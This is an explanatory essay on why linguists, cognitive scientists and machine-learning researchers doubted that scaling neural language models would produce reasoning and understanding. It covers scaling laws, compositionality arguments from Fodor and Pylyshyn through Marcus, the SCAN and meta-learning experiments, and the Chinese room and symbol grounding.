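# Why many researchers doubted that scaled neural networks would reason and understand language, and how the doubts fared

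## What was doubted, by whom, and what scaling meant

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Language models now hold conversations, write software and help to prove theorems. Before 2022, many linguists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers expected them to fall well short of this. They accepted that larger networks might write smoother prose, but thought that reasoning and understanding language would require something else. Their arguments were theoretical, some of them decades older than the technology, and concerned how meanings combine, how words connect to things, what must be built into a learner before it sees data, and whether finding patterns can amount to reasoning. Others held that much the same networks would be able to reason and understand language if they were made very much larger.

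### Networks, text prediction and size

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new numbers on. The numbers from the last layer are the network's output. The adjustable weights are called parameters, and they start at random values. Training compares the output with the right answer, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this a great many times.

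A language model can be trained on any text, because the text itself contains the right answers. The network is given a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, and the training program then checks which token did. The cross-entropy loss measures the error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token, averaged over many tokens. A network that always gave the true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base two. Raising the base of the logarithm to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

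Scaling means increasing the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the training computation, or "compute", while holding the method roughly fixed. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, about six per parameter for every token processed. People disagree about how much the method can change before it no longer counts as scaling, and the newest systems have sharpened that disagreement.

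A handful of models mark the stages of the story:

- 2019: GPT-2, from the laboratory OpenAI, with 1.5 billion parameters. It was the first to write coherent paragraphs with any consistency.
- May 2020: GPT-3, built on much the same design with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.
- November 2022: ChatGPT, a chat service that ran on a successor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 followed in March 2023.
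- Late 2024: the first reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1. A reasoning model is a language model that has had further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to work through long chains of thought. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes out before its answer. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, finds that the pace of progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled around their arrival.
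- Autumn 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) and Google's Gemini 4 family, on the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In mid-November PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* had Fable 5.2 ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of benchmark tests.

### The loss curve

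The case for scaling rests on a measurement. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of the type that the GPT series uses, the Transformer, with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When neither of the other two quantities was the bottleneck, the loss L followed a power law in each:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076 for N parameters

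L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095 for D tokens of text

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050 for compute C, spent as efficiently as possible

N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants with no deeper meaning. The exponents matter, and they are small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, if the law held that far. The same data could therefore encourage both those who believed in scaling and those who doubted it. The points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no sign of a bend over many orders of magnitude, but the curve flattens almost at once on ordinary axes. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A very wide network with six layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers.

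The line must eventually bend, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues found that their equations contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (each is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations) and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, give or take a factor of ten in the compute. They conjectured that Transformers might reach their best performance near that point. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and their formula gives a loss of about 1.76 for that much compute. In 2020, someone who expected a plateau soon after GPT-3 could have cited the scaling paper.

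Nobody knew why the law held, either. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of it, and five years later *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the question as open. Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found the same form, a power law plus a constant, for images, video and mathematics, so it was not specific to English web pages.

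A falling loss does not by itself show which abilities will appear, because the loss averages over all tokens and few of them depend on understanding. The essayist Gwern (2020) writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing at random, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on a held-out set of its own code, with a commentary by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8, and Pachocki stressed that none of this was obvious beforehand. Ability can also improve without a lower loss. Pachocki concedes,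 in a passage that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, that chain of thought greatly improves performance without improving perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, though they clearly differ in use.

### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that scaling up general learning methods is enough to produce broad intelligence, including reasoning and language understanding. Three texts are usually cited as statements of it, and they differ in how much they claim.

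Sutton (2019), a leading reinforcement learning researcher, draws a lesson from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In each field, he writes, researchers built their own knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back, until an approach that relied on more computation overtook them. He concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton generalizes from four successes and does not look for cases where a general method had plenty of computation and still failed. The essay does not mention language models. He backs search and learning, and wants agents that can discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered". A reader could accept his whole argument and still doubt that predicting human text leads to intelligence.

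Kaplan and his co-authors claimed only that larger models would continue to predict better. They left it to others to investigate whether a lower loss brings improvement on language tasks that people care about.

Gwern stated the strong version of the scaling hypothesis a few months after GPT-3, arguing that once someone finds a design that scales, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. For text, a model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning how common the letters are reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7 bits. The remaining gap must come from things the model still gets wrong, such as who is alive in a story, what a freezer does to ice cream,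 or what follows from an argument, so a model would have to get those right to close it.

The main doubt was whether training would ever produce reasoning and understanding, and Gwern lays out the case that it wouldn't. All the text in the world might contain too little signal about logic amid the noise. The networks might need to be absurdly large. Abstraction might need a different architecture, or a network might use all its capacity to absorb more facts and surface regularities. Any of these problems would have shown up as a plateau. Gwern had half expected one at about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 passed that size with no change in the trend.

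Gwern wrote that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. In nats, the loss fell by roughly a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.7. The ability to learn from examples in the prompt therefore came with a smaller improvement in prediction than Gwern thought, which makes that ability more surprising and the next such ability harder to foresee.

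According to Gwern, few laboratories believed the strong version at the time. The essay says that OpenAI did, while DeepMind held a "weak scaling hypothesis", on which researchers must still find the right algorithms one by one, roughly like the parts of a brain, and then scale up each one. Its 2022 sequel, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, says most people found the GPT-3 paper disappointing. Gwern is a partisan who wishes "shame and humiliation" on the critics and engages with hardly any of them by name, so this is good evidence of how isolated the enthusiasts felt but weaker evidence of what everyone else thought.

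### The doubters

Researchers doubted neural networks for different reasons. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky hold that children hear too little evidence to learn grammar without innate knowledge of it (the poverty of the stimulus), so a network without such knowledge should fail at grammar. Emily Bender and others could accept that a model's grammar was fluent but deny that it understood language, since text alone does not connect words to the world. Flawless sentences from a language model are therefore evidence against the Chomskyan view but not against Bender's.

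Cognitive scientists such as Gary Marcus and Brenden Lake focused on people's ability to recombine what they know. Someone who learns a new verb can immediately use it in sentences nobody has said before, but neural networks did this poorly in tests during the 2010s. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had already made a similar argument against neural networks in 1988. Judea Pearl, who helped found the mathematical study of cause and effect, objected that a system that only fits observed data cannot work out what would happen if somebody intervened.

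The doubters most awkward for the enthusiasts worked in deep learning themselves. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award for making neural networks work, and neither thought that enlarging text predictors would be enough. LeCun agreed that a machine should learn most of what it knows from unlabelled data. Gwern's essay includes his picture of intelligence as a cake, with that kind of learning as the bulk of it. But he doubted that text was the right data and next-word prediction the right task. Milder dissenters thought that scale mattered a great deal but that design still counted. Yi Tay, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes in *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias* how he and his colleagues gave an existing Google model a little extra training on a different prediction task. On some hard tests, the version with 62 billion parameters then matched the original with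 540 billion.

### Three kinds of statement

The quarrel between these people and the enthusiasts was confusing partly because three sorts of statement passed for one another.

Some doubts were reports that an existing model failed at a task. Gwern gives the example of the small text generators of the 2010s, whose stories would call a character alive and, ten sentences later, dead. Such reports could be checked at the time, and they were often accurate. But they have no bearing on a model a hundred times larger without a reason to expect the failure to last.

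An in-principle claim gives a reason but no date. Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning, however much text it sees. A single clear success refutes such a claim if there is an agreed test for the ability. There was none for "meaning", so both sides could read the same transcript and conclude they were right.

A quantitative forecast can be checked without settling what reasoning is, because it has a number, a date and a way to measure the result. In August 2021, forecasters commissioned by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, would be about 13 percent by the end of June 2022. The best score by then was about 50 percent.

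Much of what people wrote falls between these. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, predicts that bigger models "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not". It gives no date or test score, and it allows that the models will get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, so almost any gain on a reasoning test would fit the prediction. Enthusiasts were not much more careful. Gwern criticizes the experts for issuing no numerical predictions, then estimates that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reach a loss of 1.24. He gives no year for this, and when he asks what such a model could do, he answers "I don't know". *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, another post from the same circle, projects scores on named benchmarks for larger models, but warns that these scores cannot be derived directly from the scaling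 laws.

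## The argument from compositionality

The oldest doubt concerns how thoughts fit together. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple units instead of symbols and rules. They were writing about human minds, not about what engineers could build, and they did not predict that a network would fail any particular test. Later doubters drew predictions from their argument and tested them.

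### Thoughts that come in families

The argument starts from a premise that connectionists and their opponents shared, that the mind has states that represent things. Fodor and Pylyshyn then point to a fact about people that they call systematicity, which is that anyone able to think some thoughts is also able to think certain others. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone could have a few phrases of a language without this kind of ability. Unlike a native speaker, a tourist with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry must be learned separately.

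Structure explains why someone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Suppose that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, that "loves" is a transitive verb, and that English allows any noun phrase on either side of such a verb. Then anyone who knows the grammar can form both sentences, as well as "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". They can also work out what each sentence means, because its meaning follows from its parts and how they combine, a principle called compositionality. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that thoughts must also have parts, and that the mind's operations must work on those parts. The same structure would explain why someone who can infer A from "A and B" can do so whatever A and B are.

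They found nothing like this in connectionist networks. A unit stands for something, and its connections excite or inhibit other units, but these causal links don't make one unit part of another. A unit that stands for "John loves the girl" does not contain a unit that stands for "John". An engineer could build a network that represents both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", or just as easily one that represents only one of them. So the connectionist has two options. The network's units may form symbols with parts, in which case the network merely implements the symbolic theory, as a chip implements a program, and psychologists can ignore it. Or they don't, and it is an accident that people who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other.

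Fodor and Pylyshyn chose systematicity as their premise because it avoids an objection to an older argument. That argument held that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, which requires rules that apply to their own output. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland did not accept this claim, since people can barely process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity appears in three-word sentences, so an argument based on it doesn't need to assume a speaker with unlimited memory.

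The argument concerns explanation, so a behavioural test alone cannot settle it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a toy language that has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stored a plain list of the four would behave perfectly, and for so small a language a list is probably the most efficient design. But a list does not explain why every speaker should have all four sentences and not just three. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a symbolic system can also have gaps if its designer adds a rule to create them. They argue that a symbolic system needs extra work to produce gaps, while a network needs extra work to avoid them.

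### Smolensky and Chalmers reply

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, granted that systematicity comes almost free with symbols and takes ingenuity with networks. He then supplied some of the ingenuity. Suppose a network represents John by the numbers (1, 2) and the girl by (3, 1). If it represents a thought by adding up its parts, both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" come out as (4, 3), and the network cannot tell who loves whom. Smolensky's remedy is to have vectors for roles as well, say (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the beloved, and to multiply each filler by its role before adding. The product of two vectors in this sense, a tensor product, is a table of every number in one times every number in the other. With John as the lover the sum is

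| | lover | beloved |
|---|---|---|
| first number | 1 | 3 |
| second number | 2 | 1 |

and with the girl as the lover the columns change places. The network can recover who fills a role by multiplying the table by that role's vector. With less tidy role vectors, every number in the table mixes information about both people, so no single unit stands for John, yet the structure is still there to use.

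The philosopher David Chalmers thought the 1988 argument proved too much. In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), he notes that everyone, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, accepts that networks can implement a Turing machine, at least one with a finite tape, and that a Turing machine can handle structured meanings. Yet nothing in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument exempts networks that implement symbols. Chalmers compares the two to a scientist who proves that life cannot arise on any planet and, when reminded of Earth, replies that she meant any other planet. Since the argument as it stands would also rule out networks that implement symbols, some step in it must be wrong.

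Fodor and Pylyshyn worked through an example in which each unit of a network stands for one concept, then said that nothing would change if a concept were spread over many units. Chalmers argues that this last claim is their mistake. A concept with its own unit is fixed in one place, so the network can combine concepts only by switching on several units together. A distributed concept can take different forms depending on its role. He cites a network by Jeffrey Elman whose internal state after "Mary hit John" differs from its state after "John hit Mary". Chalmers admits that this flexibility makes structured meanings possible but does not guarantee them, and that the standard networks of the day did not exploit it.

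One can read Fodor and Pylyshyn more charitably, as claiming that any system without symbolic parts must fail, whether or not it is a network. That reading exempts networks that have symbolic parts, but Chalmers objects that it assumes what they had to prove. By 1994 philosophers had a series of connectionist models to argue over, and according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether any of them met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

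### Marcus and the fourth digit

Gary Marcus replaced the question of what explains systematicity with one that an experiment could answer, whether a network can extend a rule to items that were not in its training data. People do this freely. Told "if glork then frum" and then "glork", they can infer "frum". *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) argues that to do the same, a network would have to generalize outside the space of its training examples, and that the popular kind of network cannot learn to do this. Marcus suggests that an architecture that implements symbol manipulation might avoid the limitation.

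An example from a later chapter, Marcus (2003), *Relations between Variables*, makes the claim concrete. The training data are four pairs of binary strings:

1010 → 1010

0100 → 0100

1110 → 1110

0000 → 0000

Given the test item 1111, people answer 1111, but a standard network trained by gradient descent, the method of small corrections also used to train language models, answers 1110.

The arithmetic shows why. Take a network with four input units, four output units and nothing in between. Each output unit computes

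y = s(b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + w4·x4)

where the x's are the input digits, b and the w's are adjustable, and s squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. After each example, training changes each weight by

change in w_i = −η · (y − t) · x_i

where t is the correct digit and η is a small step size. The fourth input digit, x4, is 0 in every training example, so the change in w4 is always zero. If all the weights start at zero, w4 ends at zero, and the fourth digit has no influence on any output. To this network, 1111 and 1110 are the same input. It has learned to answer 1110 to the second, so it answers 1110 to the first.

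If the weights start at small random values, w4 keeps its starting value. The correct fourth digit is always 0, so every correction to the fourth output unit pushes it towards 0. Adding a middle layer does not help, because the weights leading out of the fourth input still never change.

The network's answer is defensible. If the strings are binary numbers, every number in the training data is even, so "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits the data as well as "copy all four". People just prefer the second rule. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus complains that audiences took him for an opponent of all neural networks, when he opposed only those that have very little innate structure and learn by gradient descent.

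This argument does not depend on the network's size. However many weights come out of the fourth input, none of them will change if that input is always 0 in training, but a single training example with a 1 in the fourth place would start to change them. So the argument gives a strong reason to expect failure only where the training data leave a gap. Whether it counts against large language models depends on how many gaps remain after training on much of the internet. A different design can also avoid the failure. A network that applied the same weights at every position would learn to copy digits from the first three positions and would then copy the fourth as well.

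On this argument, if a standard network is trained on many items that follow a rule, but is shown one further item only in a single bare context, it should fail almost completely when tested on that item in the contexts where the others appeared. People should find the same test easy.

### SCAN

Brenden Lake, of New York University, and Marco Baroni, a linguist then at Facebook's AI laboratory, built the test, called SCAN, which they introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). It consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. The commands use 13 words, and the sequences use six actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. "Jump around right" means repeating a right turn and a jump four times.

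They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard tool for machine translation. They tried 180 variants on every test, five times each. Each test leaves different commands out of training. For each test, the table gives the accuracy of the best variant on that test and of the variant that did best overall, which had two layers of 200 units.

| Commands kept for the test | Best variant | Best overall |
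|---|---|---|
| A random 20 percent | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions (training stopped at 22) | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| All uses of "turn left" except the bare command | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| All uses of "jump" except the bare command | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The random test shows that these networks could generalize from few examples. Trained on about 4 percent of the commands, the best overall network got 93 percent of the rest right. It could handle new commands made of pieces it had seen in many combinations.

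The gap between the results for "turn left" and "jump" fits Marcus's analysis closely. Commands such as "walk left" also produce the action LTURN, so the training data contained many examples of where LTURN belongs in a sequence. But only the bare command "jump" produced JUMP in training, so JUMP was like the fourth digit in Marcus's example. Lake and Baroni found that the network represented "run" much as it represented "look" and "walk" (similarities of 0.73 and 0.65, where 1 is identical), but did not represent "jump" as the same kind of command. The command closest to "jump" was "run", at 0.15.

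Adding examples helped, but slowly. With 8 composed uses of "jump" in training, the best network got 38.3 percent of the others right; with 16, 77.8 percent; and with 32, 88.4 percent. Even networks that scored well had odd gaps. The network trained on "turn left" correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", a gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn would have said no English speaker has.

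Lake and Baroni also tested a small English-to-French translator. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" with its translation, "je suis daxiste", to the training data. The network correctly translated only one of eight simple variations such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". For "tired", which appeared in 80 constructions in the data, it translated all eight correctly.

Lake and Baroni acknowledge that a critic could see in these results only the textbook principle that a model does well on data like its training data. They answer that people do better than the principle requires. But in 2017 they had not tested any people, and their networks started with no knowledge, so "jump" and "walk" meant nothing to the networks before training. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, disputes that SCAN necessarily tests strong generalization. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018),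 Lake, Baroni and a colleague had already made new splits that recombine familiar words, such as "jump around right" after training on "jump", "around" and "right" in other combinations. The networks did better on these but still did not learn the rules, according to the summary of this work in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were not systematic. A recurrent network that processed grammar and word meaning separately also did much better than other recurrent networks, according to *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019).

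Many researchers concluded that networks needed more structure. The Gradient's *NLP's generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it* (2018) reports on a workshop where Percy Liang of Stanford said that when training and test data are alike, "any expressive model with enough data will do the job", but that otherwise researchers must design a more correct model. Few tried the alternative of making the training data so broad that almost all the test data would resemble it.

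### A prompt that splits the command

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues at Google got a language model to solve SCAN without training it on SCAN. They used versions of GPT-3 and concentrated on the test with longer sequences, where the recurrent networks had reached 20.8 percent accuracy.

Least-to-most prompting has two stages. In the first, the prompt shows the model eight examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones. "Look around right thrice and walk" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". In the second, the model sees 14 worked translations and translates the shortest piece. The program adds the answer to the prompt before the model translates the next piece, so each answer builds on earlier ones. The team compared this method with standard prompting,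 which shows the 14 commands with only their final answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, which adds the intermediate steps but leaves out the splitting.

| Kind of prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 (100 commands only) | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| With intermediate steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| With the command split up | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

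All three rows use the same code-davinci-002 weights, so an inability to combine these meanings does not explain the 16.7 percent score. The earlier symbolic hybrids that solved SCAN had trained on more than 15,000 of its commands.

However, the result depended a good deal on human work. Zhou and colleagues wrote the 14 translations to cover the meaning of every SCAN word, and they chose how to split the commands. As *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) points out, SCAN's commands come from a grammar of only 20 rules, which is why eight examples of splitting suffice. The model also gave its answers in a Python-like shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2 for LOOK LOOK, which a short script then expanded. And a model trained on web text has already learned that "jump" is a verb like "walk", which the networks of 2017 had no way to learn. The few remaining errors look like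 earlier ones. In one, the model correctly worked out that "run around right" means four pairs of a turn and a run, but then produced nine pairs for "thrice" instead of twelve.

In a second task, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words. With 12 words, standard prompting never succeeded, chain-of-thought prompting succeeded 31.8 percent of the time, and least-to-most prompting succeeded 74.0 percent of the time. Least-to-most prompting therefore helped the model solve longer problems than those in its examples, but accuracy still fell with length. Long multiplication, which has many dependent steps, is a harder test of the same kind.

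These results suggested that large language models generalize in two ways. The first relies on gradual changes to the weights during training and has the weaknesses that Marcus described. The second is in-context learning, in which the weights stay fixed and the network works out what to do from examples in its prompt. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) concludes that compositionality can arise, at least in some cases, as an emergent property of in-context learning. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* reports one suggestion for why predicting text might produce this ability. A large enough body of text contains many passages that introduce something new and then use it, so training to predict the text would give the network practice in learning from context. Lake and Baroni set up this kind of practice deliberately.

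### Practice in composing

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They used an ordinary Transformer with 1.4 million parameters and no symbolic parts, and changed only its training.

The network trained on 100,000 examples, or episodes, each with its own small language. A program generated random rules for each one, in which four made-up words each stood for a coloured circle and three others acted on their neighbours, for example by repeating them or reversing their order. The network received up to 14 phrases with their translations and had to translate new ones. Because the meanings changed every time, storing them in its weights didn't help, and the network had to learn to infer them from the phrases it was given. This is meta-learning, or learning to learn. It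 also closes Marcus's gap through sheer volume of training, because a word that appeared alone in one episode had appeared in every sort of role in others.

Lake and Baroni tested 25 people on the same kind of task. People gave the exact rule-following answer 80.7 percent of the time, and 72.5 percent of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. The network scored 82.4 and 77.8 percent when it sampled its answers in proportion to their probability. Its most systematic run was right every time when it gave its single most probable answer. Some of its errors resembled people's, partly because Lake and Baroni had included human-like errors in its training. Translating word for word, as if every word were the name of a colour, accounted for 24.4 percent of people's errors and 56.3 percent of the network's.

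They applied a similar method to SCAN, reshuffling the meanings of its words during training. An ordinary Transformer got 99.27 percent of the "jump" commands wrong, about the same as the recurrent networks six years earlier, while the meta-trained Transformer got 0.22 percent wrong. Meta-training also reduced the error on commands with "around right" from 51.13 to 0.04 percent. On COGS, which tests whether a model can produce the logical form of English sentences, it reduced the error for new words in known sentence types from 6.08 to 0.87 percent.

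The meta-trained network still got everything wrong on the SCAN test with longer sequences and on three kinds of COGS sentence with new and more complex structure. Lake and Baroni say that the network can handle a new problem if its training episodes included problems of that type, but that meta-learning alone will not take it beyond those types. Marcus's limit now applies to new kinds of rule rather than new uses of words.

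### Failures found in 2025 and 2026

Two groups have since analysed the 2023 network. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Woydt, Wüst and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt compared its 200 validation episodes with the training episodes. When they ignored which word had which label and colour, 179 of the 200 used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. They also reran the test episodes and found three on which the network was right only 41, 52 and 54 percent of the time. In the worst of these, it mistook a word meaning "twice" for one meaning "thrice", although the examples distinguished them.

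Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on rule-following answers, so its errors cannot come from imitating people's. They kept the study examples from the human experiment and changed the phrase to translate. Of 100 random phrases, the network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under some assignments and 25 under none. For a phrase of the form "A surround B after B thrice", it gave the intended answer in 46 percent of assignments, or 70 percent if another possible way to group the words is also accepted. It had succeeded on "B surround B after B thrice" in the same languages. Accuracy also depended on which colour the network had seen only in isolation, ranging from 62 percent for green to 16 percent for yellow. Shuffling the study examples raised most of these figures but left the pattern in place.

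Their clearest result was about repetition. In training, a rule could produce between two and eight circles. The network learned new words meaning "repeat" any number of times in that range, though less reliably towards eight. It could not learn a word meaning "repeat nine times" or "repeat once", which is just copying. Copying is Marcus's identity rule, which a neural network had also failed to learn twenty-eight years earlier. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those either.

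Nobody knows how people would do on the new phrases, because Lake and Baroni tested people on only a handful. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would manage. This is hard to doubt for repeating something nine times, but less clear for the longer phrases, because people made mistakes about a fifth of the time on the original ones.

Both groups draw a conclusion about neural networks in general from a network with about a thousandth of GPT-2's parameters, so their evidence about scaling is indirect. The evidence on larger models is more limited and mixed. GPT-4 scored 58 percent on the 2023 task, well below people, according to Lake and Baroni's supplement, as cited by Goodale and Mascarenhas. But GPT-4 had not been trained specifically on such puzzles, and the figure predates reasoning models. In images, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025)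 reports that accuracy fell by 27 to 95 percent on combinations of features left out of training. Adding more images of the same combinations was not enough to fix this, but increasing the variety of the features helped, even with the same number of images. Image generators also had persistent trouble with objects and their parts, according to the computer scientist Davis in *Reports on Informal Experiments*.

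*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) makes a more theoretical case against relying on scale. An undivided network tends to need more examples to generalize reliably as the number of dimensions of the problem grows. A network of loosely connected modules can sometimes generalize reliably from a constant number of examples, provided that its modules match the parts of the task. That condition is hard to meet for language, because nobody can list the parts in advance.

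Across these results, more varied training data often closes the kind of gap Marcus described, while more parameters or more of the same data does not. Scaling language models increased model size, data quantity and variety together, because a larger sample of the web is also more varied. It is therefore hard to say whether "scale alone" produced whatever systematic generalization these models have, and the question may not have a clear answer.

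### Which claim survives

The claim that small standard networks do not generalize systematically after ordinary training has held up very well. Recurrent networks failed the "jump" test in 2017, a Transformer failed it in 2023, and the meta-trained network failed a rule-level version of it in 2026.

The leading critics left room for some networks to generalize compositionally. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement symbols, and Marcus exempted most possible designs from his criticism. The stronger claim that no network could do so is false, since at least one had succeeded on the "jump" test by 2023 at the latest.

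The remaining claim is that networks need built-in symbols. They don't need them to pass these tests, since neither the 2023 Transformer nor GPT-3 had any, though GPT-3 got some help from its prompt. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can still reply that a network that passes must have come to implement symbols during training. That may be true, and Woydt and colleagues are right that researchers would have to examine a network's internal representations, not just its answers, to find out. But if ordinary training can produce symbols in a network that started without them, the 1988 argument gives forecasters no reason to expect that a larger network trained on more varied text will fail to develop them.

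## The argument from symbol grounding

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked how symbols combine into thoughts. The symbol grounding problem is the separate question of what connects a symbol to the thing it stands for, so that "John" means John. Philosophers and psychologists first raised it against rule-based programs, the kind of system that Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred to networks. Linguists later raised it against language models.

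### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he didn't, as a person would. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

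The philosopher Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested this by imagining himself doing the program's work. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching shapes with other shapes and choosing which shapes to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions, or that the shapes he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he understands nothing of the story. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

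The most common objection was that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders answered that he would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle thought the two were nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". A defender can still object that Searle's reply assumes the man would be aware of any understanding inside him.

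According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle meant to show that digital computers cannot understand language, now or in the future. His argument contains no prediction that engineers could test, because he assumed from the start that the program's answers were perfect. A language model that wrote flawless Chinese would therefore neither weaken nor strengthen it.

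The psychologist Harnad (1990) named the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* and proposed a solution. He described someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols that also need defining. He thought this was difficult but perhaps possible, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on their own language and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary, and that a purely symbolic program was closer to this second position.

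His solution starts with the senses. A learner stores copies of what horses look like, which is enough to tell two horses apart. It then learns which features separate horses from everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. New words can build on old ones. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can pick out a zebra the first time they see one.

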